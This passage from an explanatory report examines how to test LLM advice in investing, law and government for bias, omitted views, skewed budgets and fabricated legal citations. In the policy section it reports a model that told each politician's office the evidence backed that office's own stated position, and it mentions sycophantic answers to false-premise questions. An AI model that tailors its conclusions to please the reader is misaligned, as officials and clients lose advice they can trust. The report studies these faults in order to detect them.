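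| Risk | Models' portfolios | World fund | ChatGPT after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one country | Over 93% of shares from the US | 59% | About 80% |
| Dependence on a few industries | Higher, especially technology | Lower | Reduced, but still above the fund |
| Following trends (share in the three most-traded stocks) | Up to 27.9% | 9% | No significant difference from the fund |
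| Picking stocks or using active managers | Over 51% | None | Reduced by more than 32% |
| Fees | Higher | About 0.07% a year | Reduced, but still above the fund |

A narrower instruction that the client did not want to pay management fees helped less. It did not significantly reduce fees, and ChatGPT still put over 48% into single stocks or actively managed funds. Without the instructions, two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had similar problems and concentrated their investments even more in a few industries.

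The world fund is a questionable standard for some of these clients because it consists entirely of shares. Copilot put over 46% of cautious investors' money into government bonds, which Winder and colleagues counted as dependence on one sector, but those bonds may be good advice for a cautious 50-year-old. The higher risks did not clearly reduce returns over the next 18 months. Only Copilot did significantly worse than the fund after allowing for how much prices varied, though the boom in technology shares probably helped the other two.

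GPT-5.2 diversified much better in the test by Choukhmane and colleagues. It put most of the money for risky investments into broad funds, and only 2% to 3% of a typical holder's wealth into individual stocks or into assets such as gold and cryptocurrency. The newer model may explain the difference, but the requests also differed. Winder and colleagues asked for a table of products with their stock-market symbols, which encourages a model to name companies. GPT-5.2 still gave poor advice on job loss. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, even when they had savings to draw on. A detailed request written by the researchers reduced this problem.

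Models' advice can also be compared with that of human advisers, though they have faults too. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, gave 190 private-bank advisers descriptions of ten invented clients and had them choose one of seven portfolios for each, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7). The advisers' choices averaged 3.68. Given the same descriptions, ChatGPT averaged about 3.5 and Gemini about 2.5.

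The human advisers' average may itself be wrong. Advisers who owned more shares tended to have clients who owned more, and were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the invented clients. Gemini's recommendations showed the same bias when the request described the human adviser and the adviser's own investments, but not when Baeckström and Matkovskyy removed that description. ChatGPT's showed almost none with or without it. A bank should therefore keep details about its staff out of the request.

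The researchers give inconsistent estimates of how much the models' caution would cost clients. Their abstract puts the loss at 1% to 7% of final wealth over 20 years, but their introduction puts Gemini's shortfall at 49,000 for every 100,000 invested. The finding that the models are cautious is more certain than the size of the loss, but it depends on whom they are compared with. ChatGPT and Gemini recommended less risk than private bankers did, while GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks than ordinary Americans hold.

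A single risk score would also hide part of the problem. A portfolio with 60% in cash and 40% in three American technology companies is both too cautious and too concentrated. The assessor should score the share in stocks separately from how widely the stocks are spread, and compare each with what a qualified adviser would accept for that client. The assessor should also check separately for bias towards particular products, because *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that models systematically favoured some over others. A bank using such a model could end up steering all its customers towards the same few funds.

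### Legal advice and how people describe their problems

Since a legal answer seldom contains a portfolio to measure, the assessor can record which rights it mentions, what deadline it gives, what next step it recommends and whether it suggests seeing a lawyer. The assessor can check separately whether the cases it cites exist.

Some legal advice ends in a number, such as an opening offer in a negotiation. In 2024, Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, for example on bargaining over a car. Across 42 versions of the questions, names common among women and racial minorities led to worse outcomes, and names common among Black women led to the worst. Adding a relevant figure to the request, such as a market price, counteracted the gap between names, but descriptive details had mixed effects and sometimes widened it. A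 law firm could supply the amounts from comparable settlements and test whether the gap closes.

Newer models do not show one consistent pattern. In a test by Tonneau and colleagues that included legal questions to GPT-5.2, Black users seemed to gain or lose depending on how the request signalled race.

How a client describes a legal problem may matter more than the client's name. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve someone without a lawyer. Such people often leave out important facts, bury them in a long story or rely on mistaken ideas about the law. Standard tests of legal AI give the model a clear question with the irrelevant details removed, so a high score shows how well the model might serve a lawyer.

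Lou and Shin tested whether poor wording lowers accuracy by giving 100 multiple-choice law exam questions to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. They added a typing error to every second, third or fourth word, or surrounded the question with sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed.

This supports the concern only weakly. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so some of the changes in ranking may be chance. The test questions were also unrealistic, since few people misspell every second word or describe a sunset in the middle of a legal question. Larger models may cope better. The test also left out the more serious problem of missing facts. Lou and Shin cite earlier work in which training models to reason step by step made them 24% less likely, on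 average, to decline to answer unanswerable questions.

A more realistic test would give a model two accounts of the same problem, one as a lawyer would write it and one as a lay person would. Lou and Shin describe an experiment in which lay people and lawyers each wrote up a claim from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who had written which, rated the lay versions lower overall. For the tenant facing eviction, a lawyer would state the date of the court order and ask about an appeal. The tenant might write that a letter came "the other week" and ask whether the landlord can really do this. A good answer to the tenant would ask for the date and warn that the time to appeal may be short.

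Suppose the model gives the right deadline, or asks for the missing date, in 92% of the lawyers' accounts and 71% of the tenants'. The assessor can then correct one kind of flaw at a time in the tenants' accounts. If correcting the spelling raises the score to 73% and adding the missing dates raises it to 90%, the missing dates explain most of the gap. The legal service should then ask every client for the date of the order before the model answers.

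## Testing policy advice and case summaries for officials

A model can bias a policy brief through the options it lists, the evidence it cites, the groups its summary leaves out and the way it allocates money. A housing brief that never mentions rent subsidies, for example, can make a rent cap look like the only way to help tenants. Such a brief has no applicant whose name an assessor could change to test for bias. Matched pairs can still expose some of these faults, but the assessor also needs a list of what the brief should contain, because a reader may not notice what is missing.

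### Care records of men and women

Officials also read summaries about individual people, which are easier to test. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from the records of a London council. Rickman left out records whose facts depended on sex, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and had Llama 3 rewrite the rest with the person's sex changed. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B dated from 2024 and the other two from 2019.

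Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but Gemma's did:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" is so common because Gemma often began a woman's summary by saying that the text described her needs, but stated a man's needs directly. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications". The overall gap was smaller than such examples suggest. Words about physical health appeared 4.7% more often in men's summaries, and words about mental health 8.1% more often.

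Gemma mostly left out women's conditions rather than inventing men's. When Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms, only 18 mentions had no basis in the original record. One weakness of the study is that Llama 3 also rewrote the records, which may have made them easier for Llama 3 to summarise consistently. That would not explain why Gemma described men and women differently.

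Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary plays down her illness could receive less help, although Rickman did not test whether social workers would decide differently. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that over half of England's councils use LLMs to support social workers, but that it is unclear which models. According to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Google replied that Gemma was already in its third generation. A council therefore needs to repeat the test on the model it currently uses.

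Testers should also check the software that measures the results. Rickman tried three programs that rate how positive a text sounds, and discarded one because it gave different ratings to the male and female versions of the same record before any model had summarised them.

### Whose views a summary leaves out

A summary of a public consultation can leave out an entire point of view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten policy questions and tested how well 18 models summarised them. The models under-represented less common opinions, and the input order also affected their summaries.

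The size of the effect is uncertain because a program scored the summaries. The researchers trained it on 3,600 sets of human ratings and tested it on another 900, where its scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48 (1 would be perfect agreement). General-purpose LLMs did worse, never exceeding 0.4. A ministry should therefore not rely on one LLM to judge whether another has summarised a consultation fairly.

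*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found similar omissions when five models summarised debates in the European Parliament. The models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and served left-of-centre parties better than others. The difference between parties came mainly from omissions rather than misstatements.

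Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no difference. Having them first summarise each speech under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and then combine the results reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle, but the gaps between parties and languages remained. Prompts may work better in other settings. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that one prompting method improved coverage of minority opinions in larger models, but less reliably in smaller ones.

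Common scoring software compares a summary's words or general meaning with the original, so a summary that describes an opponent of a law as a supporter can still score well. Cunningham and colleagues instead extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with that person's speech.

### Which option the evidence supports

A model may also tailor its account of the evidence to the reader. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes a small test in which a model drafted replies to the offices of two German politicians. Both offices asked what the evidence on regulating AI most strongly supported. The model told the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and told the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, that it favoured caution. It expressed medium confidence both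 times.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the two emails also expressed different opinions. Esken's office supported strong regulation and feared that a few firms would dominate the market, while Merz's office worried about the cost of compliance. The model may have been agreeing with those opinions, whatever the party. To separate the two explanations, a ministry needs four emails:

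| | Worried about market dominance | Worried about compliance costs |
|---|---|---|
| **From the SPD** | Email 1 | Email 2 |
| **From the CDU** | Email 3 | Email 4 |

The model is responding to the party if its answer changes between parties that express the same worry, and to the stated opinion if its answer changes between worries within one party.

The named source of an argument can also affect how a model rates it. AlgorithmWatch had a model rate an argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 0.78 when the prompt credited a university economics institute and 0.58 when it credited the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model treated the argument as implausible coming from the foundation. Many people would find a case for nuclear power more convincing if it came from an opponent. Similar changes to other prompts did not always have such effects.

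### The 2025 tariff formula

The best-known claim that a chatbot shaped government policy is about the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025. The White House took the US trade deficit with each country, divided it by US imports from that country and halved the result. If the US imported $100 billion of goods from a country and exported $60 billion to it, the tariff would be (100 − 60) / 100 / 2, or 20%. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out that the formula does not measure foreign tariffs or other trade barriers, although the White House said it had calculated them.

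Roberts (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, relayed reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all produced a version of the formula when users asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits. This does not prove that an official asked a chatbot, because dividing the deficit by imports is so simple that a person could easily think of it without one.

Some evidence also suggests that the formula had a human origin. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) reported that Trump personally chose the formula. The newspaper could not establish who proposed it, but the formula resembled a method that Peter Navarro, a trade adviser, had published during Trump's first term. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reported that Navarro had urged Trump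 to consider a formula based on trade deficits. According to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*, Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan write in their 2026 book *Regime Change* that Trump and Navarro worked out the rates together. Someone may still have used a chatbot, but showing this would require a record of the request or a witness. AlgorithmWatch repeats the chatbot claim but calls it "admittedly unprovable".

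### Dividing a social budget

A budget makes a model's priorities measurable. In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas, split into 72 categories. The prompt gave Spain $390 billion and Germany $1.2 trillion, and described each country's main problems. Each model answered six times for each country, producing 48 budgets. The models differed most strikingly on pensions and other spending on older people:

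| | Share for Spain | Share for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Grok-4 (calculated from the averages) | About 11% | About 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| Average of the four models | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| Approximate actual spending | 40–45% | 40–45% |

For Spain, the gap between GPT-4o and Claude is about $69 billion. DeepSeek's own proposals also varied widely across runs, giving Spanish health care between 7% and 24% of the budget. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for both countries, despite the different problems in the prompt.

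Compared with actual spending, the models gave far less to pensions, less to health, about twice as much to employment and over four times as much to housing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. But the prompt for Spain mentioned youth unemployment and the housing crisis, so the models may partly have been responding to that wording.

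The comparison is also uneven. In the figures for actual spending, pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing take up more than 90% of the budget. That leaves little for education, justice and the environment, which the models also had to fund. A fairer comparison uses only the five areas with figures on both sides and asks how the money within them was divided:

| Area | Models' average share | Approximate actual share |
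|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 15% | 2% |
| Family | 10% | 10% |

On this basis the gaps for health and family almost disappear. The models still give pensions only about half their actual share, and the excess for housing and employment grows.

Actual spending may not be the right standard, since a government may want to spend more on housing. But it has already promised most pensions by law and cannot halve them next year. A ministry would get more useful advice by giving the model the existing budget and legal commitments and asking what to change.

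Two of the study's other claims need caution. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán say the models neglected politically sensitive categories, such as care for unaccompanied migrant children, because none consistently received more than 1%, but with 72 categories the average share is only 1.4%. Their significance tests seem to treat related categories as independent. For Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions, they report a test statistic of 555, but the maximum when comparing six runs with six is 36. The difference between those two models is still convincing, because Claude's six answers all lay between about 24% and 26%.

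### Choosing between immigrants

Advice on individual cases can also imply a policy, such as a preference for skilled workers. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a US immigration officer and choose between two invented applicants, 10,000 times each. The applicants differed in nine characteristics, including sex, education, occupation, country of origin and plans for work. Mao and Zhao compared the models' choices with those people made in an earlier experiment.

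They used a statistical model that gives each characteristic a score. If two applicants are otherwise identical and one scores d points higher, the probability of choosing that applicant is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

With GPT-4, a doctor scored 2.68 points more than a janitor, which gives a probability of 94%. The same calculation for other characteristics gives these results:

| Choice between otherwise identical applicants | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
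|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor over janitor | 68% | 88% | 94% |
| Woman over man | 53% | 58% | 63% |
| Iraqi over Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |

Unlike people, the models were not biased against Iraqis in their choices. But when Mao and Zhao interviewed the models, their answers included stereotypes, such as a suggestion that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. An assessor who relied on the interviews would have predicted the models' choices incorrectly.

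Mao and Zhao conclude that the models favoured high-status occupations more than people did. Part of the difference may arise because the models apply their preferences more consistently, which would raise the scores for every characteristic. For people, being a doctor instead of a janitor counted 1.2 times as much as having an American job contract instead of still having to look for work. For GPT-4, the ratio was only 0.6. Still, a janitor would fare much worse with GPT-4, which would choose the janitor over the doctor about one time in sixteen, compared with about one time in three for people. These figures do not predict actual decisions, because both models date from 2024 or earlier and real officers apply legal criteria instead of choosing between two people.

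### Countries and subjects that models know less well

Training data come mostly from a few languages and countries, and *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) warns policymakers that models perform worse elsewhere. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested this kind of weakness in Romania. Lucau and Voicu gave six models 15 bills and asked them to write the memorandum that explains each bill's purpose. Each model wrote five versions for each bill, 450 in all. Another LLM then rated how closely each version matched the official memorandum, from 1 to 5.

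GPT-5-chat, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged 3.75 to 4.0. The average across all models was 4.53 for bills that implemented EU directives or changed procedures, but 3.93 for a bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution. Memoranda on EU directives tend to follow a familiar pattern, whereas the reasons for the religious grant depended on Romanian politics. For bills of that kind, the models gave plausible reasons that had no basis in the official memorandum.

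The gap is larger than it looks, because the judge never gave a score below 3. But the evidence comes from only 15 bills, and Lucau and Voicu inferred how familiar each subject was instead of measuring it. Longer answers also scored higher, and the stronger models wrote about twice as much as the Llama models, so length may explain part of the difference between them. Advice can also closely match the official memorandum without being good, since a bill's sponsors may leave out inconvenient reasons. A ministry in a smaller country should test models on local matters too, because a model that handles EU law well may know little about the country's own politics.

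### A test for a ministry

Before a model writes the brief on capping rent rises, the ministry asks experts who disagree about rent caps to list what a fair brief must contain. They might agree on ten points in favour of a cap and ten against. For case summaries, a checklist may already exist in the agency's own records. For example, the Canadian child-welfare agency that worked with Moon and colleagues writes each family a plan with objectives, activities and deadlines.

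The ministry then submits the same request several times. If the model leaves out a certain point in 30% of its briefs, a single brief has a 70% chance of including it, in which case the ministry would not notice that the model sometimes omits it. The chance that ten briefs all include it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

Next, the ministry changes one detail, such as the minister's party, and repeats the runs. People who don't know which version they are reading count the points on the experts' list. The ministry can check their work by deleting a point from a few briefs and seeing whether they notice. With two models, the average results might look like this:

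| Model and minister's party | Points for a cap (out of 10) | Points against (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, left-wing minister | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Model A, right-wing minister | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Model B, left-wing minister | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Model B, right-wing minister | 7.3 | 7.5 |

If repeated runs of the same request differ by only about half a point, Model A is adapting the brief to the minister's party. Model B is not, but it still leaves out about a quarter of the points. Comparing models would not reveal a point they all omit, such as the effect of a cap on lodgers, so the ministry also needs the experts' list. Models can share a tendency, as in the budget study, where all four gave pensions a low share.

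Swapping a country or a social group takes more care, because the right advice may differ. A pension brief for Germany, for example, should differ from one for Spain. To test for prejudice about a country, the ministry can put all the relevant facts in the request and change only the name. This works best for countries whose real figures are similar, because a model may give less weight to facts that conflict with its training data.

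### What neutrality can mean

The experts need some idea of neutrality to decide what a fair brief must contain. The simplest is to give each side equal space. This makes it harder for officials to favour their own side, but it also gives a refuted claim as much room as a well-supported one, and someone still has to decide which positions count as sides. Models may narrow the range of positions considered. *POW* (2025) found that most models' default positions were left-wing and liberal, and that models differed in how wide a range of views they would present. Later versions of Llama covered a wider range, up to half of the political map the researchers used, but Llama 4's default position was still clearly left-wing and liberal.

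Another approach gives each view space in proportion to its support. This suits a consultation summary, because officials want to know how many people held each view. But the counts may not reflect public opinion, because people choose whether to reply and an organised campaign can send hundreds of identical letters. Counts cannot settle every question either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a majority in a survey cannot justify taking away a minority's fundamental rights. It also recommends reporting disagreements between evaluators instead of averaging them.

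Neutrality can also mean a fair procedure. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) emphasises equal voice, mutual respect and giving reasons, and warns against merging different views into a false consensus. On this view, a good argument belongs in the brief even if only three people made it. But someone has to judge which arguments are good enough to include.

People have also long disagreed about whether a representative should act as a delegate, who respects people's judgement and does what they want now, or as a trustee, who serves their long-term interests and may protect them from short-sighted choices. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) shows that the role a model is given can change its answers. On universal health care, GPT-4o's agreement with its own default view and the expert consensus was 0.65 as a delegate and 1.00 as a trustee. But on raising the minimum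 wage, Claude Sonnet's agreement was lower as a trustee, at 0.28 compared with 0.36 as a delegate. Voters cannot remove a model as they can an elected trustee, which is a good reason to leave the choice of values to the minister.

Different parts of a brief need different rules. An estimate of how many homes a rent cap would prevent from being built should be as accurate as possible and the same for every reader. Whether that loss is worth the extra security for existing tenants is a question of values, so the brief should explain who would gain and lose under each option. The consultation summary should give the number of people who held each view and include every distinct argument, however rare. If the ministry records these rules in advance, an assessor can fail a model that changes its estimate of lost homes to suit the minister's party, without deciding whether rent caps are fair.

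## Checking facts and sources: fabricated citations and unsupported claims

A brief can cover every point on the experts' list and still cite studies that do not exist, or real ones that do not support its claims. An assessor has to look for omissions, fabricated citations and unsupported claims separately, because a check that finds one can miss the others.

### Why models state plausible falsehoods

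Researchers often call a model's false statements "hallucinations". In 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang explained them as ordinary statistical errors that later training fails to remove. A model can learn spelling from regularities in its training text, but it cannot work out a birthday from a person's name, or the volume and page where a judgment appears from the names of the parties. Kalai and colleagues showed that after the first stage of training, the share of facts without such regularities that a model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of these facts appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of them wrong.

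Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a citation can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the level of confidence the user requires. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

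p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to decline. A law firm can use the same scoring to compare products, with a value of t that reflects how much worse a wrong deadline is than no deadline.

The 20% in the example applies to a model that answers every question from memory. A finished product can do better if its model declines to answer when unsure or reads the source first.

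Results from Japan fit the theory. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2024 and 2025, write 189 answers to bar exam questions. A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 14.8% were false, compared with 66.9% of 441 mentions of precedents. Writers probably discuss an article of the civil code far more often than any one judgment, so the theory would predict more errors on precedents. However, nobody outside the companies can count how often each appeared in the training text.

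### Four grades of failure

The memo on a tenant's eviction appeal could go wrong in at least four ways:

| Failure | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The memo cites a judgment that no court gave | Looking up the citation |
| Misquoted source | The judgment exists but does not contain the quoted sentence | Searching the judgment for the words |
| Unsupported claim | The judgment concerns unpaid rent and sets no deadline for appeals | Reading the relevant passage |
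| Omitted exception | The memo gives the general limit of 28 days but not the 14-day limit for this kind of order | Separate research by someone who knows the field |

The table lists failures from easiest to hardest to detect, not by how much harm they cause. If the memo supports a correct deadline with an invented case, the solicitor may face an angry judge, but the tenant can still appeal. The tenant may lose the home if the memo omits the 14-day limit, even if every citation is correct. An assessor should therefore record both the grade of an error and what would happen if someone acted on it.

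Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, also covers real cases that a later court has overturned. Lawyers find these with a citator, a database of how later courts have treated each judgment. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that offers a free tool for looking up US citations. The tool shows whether a case exists and where to read it, but not whether it supports the lawyer's point.

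Correcting a fabricated quotation can leave a more serious error in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but kept the false statements of law.

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that evaluators should ask whether a legal claim has *warrant*. To provide warrant, the source must exist, support the claim, apply to this jurisdiction and these facts, be in force on the relevant date, and have the authority that the answer gives it. A judge's dissent, for example, may state a rule clearly without making it law.

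Suppose someone has lost a US federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a model whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model's answer is yes, with a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and does set a 30-day limit for civil appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 would wrongly give up. Software that checks only whether the citation exists, is relevant and contains the stated number would accept this wrong answer.

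To try out the idea, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 answers to six difficult questions and labelled 42 pairs of claims and sources. The exercise shows that assessors can apply the labels, but it does not measure how often models fail, because the two researchers wrote the answers themselves. The most useful label may be "partial support", for a source that supports a narrower statement than the one in the answer. In the example, the rule supports "ordinary civil appeals are due within 30 days" but not "your appeal is due within 30 days".

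The same grades work outside law. A credit memo may correctly quote a company's debt from the wrong year's annual report. A policy brief may cite a real study of adults as evidence about teenagers.

### Error rates from 2024 to 2026

The first large studies found high error rates. In 2024, Matthew Dahl, Varun Magesh, Mirac Suzgun and Daniel Ho asked general models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Magesh and others then tested legal research products that fetched documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that 17% to 33% of these products' answers still contained hallucinations. The two studies used different questions, so the difference in their results does not measure how much fetching documents helps. Both also tested products that their makers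 have since replaced.

Each step of retrieval-augmented generation can fail. Software divides the legal texts into passages, searches for those that best match the question, and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from them. The search may miss a passage containing a relevant exception, or return a version that parliament has since amended. The model may also misread the right passage or add something from memory that no passage contains. To find out which step failed, an assessor can give the model the correct passage directly. If the error remains, better search will not fix it.

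*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) reports a test of eight such systems, which combined two search methods with four models. The search methods were BM25, which looks for shared words, and E5, which compares meanings. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Software split each answer into factual claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or contradicted. Das and colleagues then repeated the test for six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, half on each law.

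The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. It leaves out the two systems that used the model Mixtral 8x7B, which were not in the second test.

| Search method and model | GDPR, original questions | Civil code, original questions | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
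| Shared words, GPT-4 | 30.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Shared words, GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| Meaning, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Meaning, GPT-4 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Meaning, GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |

On the original questions, the eight systems' rates ran from 8% to 48%, and GPT-5 with the shared-words search did best. On the civil code, that system's rate was 33.8%, level with one of the Llama systems, and the older GPT-4 did better than GPT-5. Das and colleagues conclude that the expert's questions confirmed the main trends, but this holds for Llama, which did badly on both sets, and not for GPT-5. A firm that chose its product from the original results could have picked the wrong one for its own lawyers' questions.

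The figures for contradicted claims alone are harder to trust. With the shared-words search, GPT-5 supposedly contradicted the law in 16.6% of its answers to the original civil-code questions, yet only 8.3% of those answers had a claim that was either unsupported or contradicted. The first rate cannot exceed the second if both use the same labels. Das and colleagues may have compared the claims with different reference texts for the two measures, but either way, 8% may be too low for the best system. They also call for experts to review the labels in future work.

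A model can have a low error rate because its answers contain few claims. When Choi and colleagues supplied no sample answers or statutes, 34.7% of o3's references to the law were false, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o's. But o3 made 681 references in 21 answers and GPT-4o made 103, and the law professors who marked the exams gave o3 an average of 29.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o 16.2. Neither score is good, but a firm that compared only the shares of false references would have chosen the model with the lower score. When the researchers added the relevant statutes to prompts that already had sample answers, the share of false references fell for every model, with the largest drop for Claude 3 Opus, from 17.6% to 5.1%.

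None of these models is current. Even GPT-5, released in August 2025, has had several successors. Newer models probably invent fewer cases, but a more recent test suggests that subtler faults remain. Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, tested how well models write legal briefs. According to Hicks, even the strongest sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases cited in such a brief would be real, so checking that they exist would not reveal these faults.

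### Why a small error rate spoils many answers

Das and colleagues report two rates that suppliers could easily confuse. The *claim-level* rate is the share of claims that are faulty, and the *answer-level* rate is the share of answers with at least one faulty claim. For GPT-5 with the shared-words search, only 1.5% of claims about the GDPR were faulty, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one faulty claim, because each answer made 17.9 claims on average.

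If each claim has a probability p of being faulty, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with m claims has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 0.015 and m = 17.9, the formula gives 24%, fairly close to the 20.1% that Das and colleagues observed, but the match is partly luck. The 1.5% is an average of each answer's own error rate, so a claim in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer. In the detailed counts, 51 claims across the 149 answers were faulty, or about 1.9% of all claims. At that rate, the formula predicts 29%.

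The observed rate is lower mainly because errors cluster. Of the 30 faulty answers, 15 had one faulty claim and 15 had between two and five, as one would expect if a missed passage or a misunderstood question causes several faulty claims at once. Differences in answer length explain only about two points of the gap. Because of this clustering, assessors have to measure the answer-level rate directly, as they can't reliably calculate it from the claim-level rate.

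Longer answers can also cancel out better accuracy per claim. With the same search method, Mixtral 8x7B got 3.4% of its claims about the GDPR wrong, more than twice GPT-5's rate. But it made only about ten claims per answer, and 20.1% of its answers had a fault, exactly the same share as GPT-5's. The claim-level rate matters most to a solicitor who needs one deadline from an answer, while the answer-level rate matters to one who sends the whole memo to a client. If errors were independent, a model making 18 claims per answer would need a claim-level rate below about 0.3% to keep faulty answers below 5%.

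### Questions that assume something false

A tenant might ask how to file the form that extends the time for an appeal, when no such form exists. To answer well, the model must first correct this mistake. A sycophantic model may instead describe how to fill in the form.

Das and colleagues included questions with false premises, such as how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. The original set had only 13 of these questions, too few for firm conclusions, but the expert wrote many more. Among GDPR questions, all six systems had their highest error rates on those with false premises, from 11.5% for GPT-4 with the meaning-based search to 53.9% for Llama with the shared-words search. The pattern was weaker for the civil code, where four of the six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general research questions, and the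 two GPT-4 systems did slightly better.

How a question was framed also affected accuracy, but questions framed for lay people did not always get worse answers. On the original civil-code questions, Llama with the shared-words search gave faulty answers to 26% of those framed for legal experts and 80% of those framed for ordinary citizens. GPT-5 with the same search gave faulty answers to 12% and 3%, respectively. An assessor should therefore include both kinds of question, and some with false premises, with enough of each to report the results separately.

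### Incidents in courts and governments

Fabricated citations and unsupported claims have reached official documents, but it is often unclear whether AI caused them. People invented and misread sources long before LLMs existed. An assessor who collects incidents as evidence has to record separately what was wrong and how anyone knows that a model was involved.

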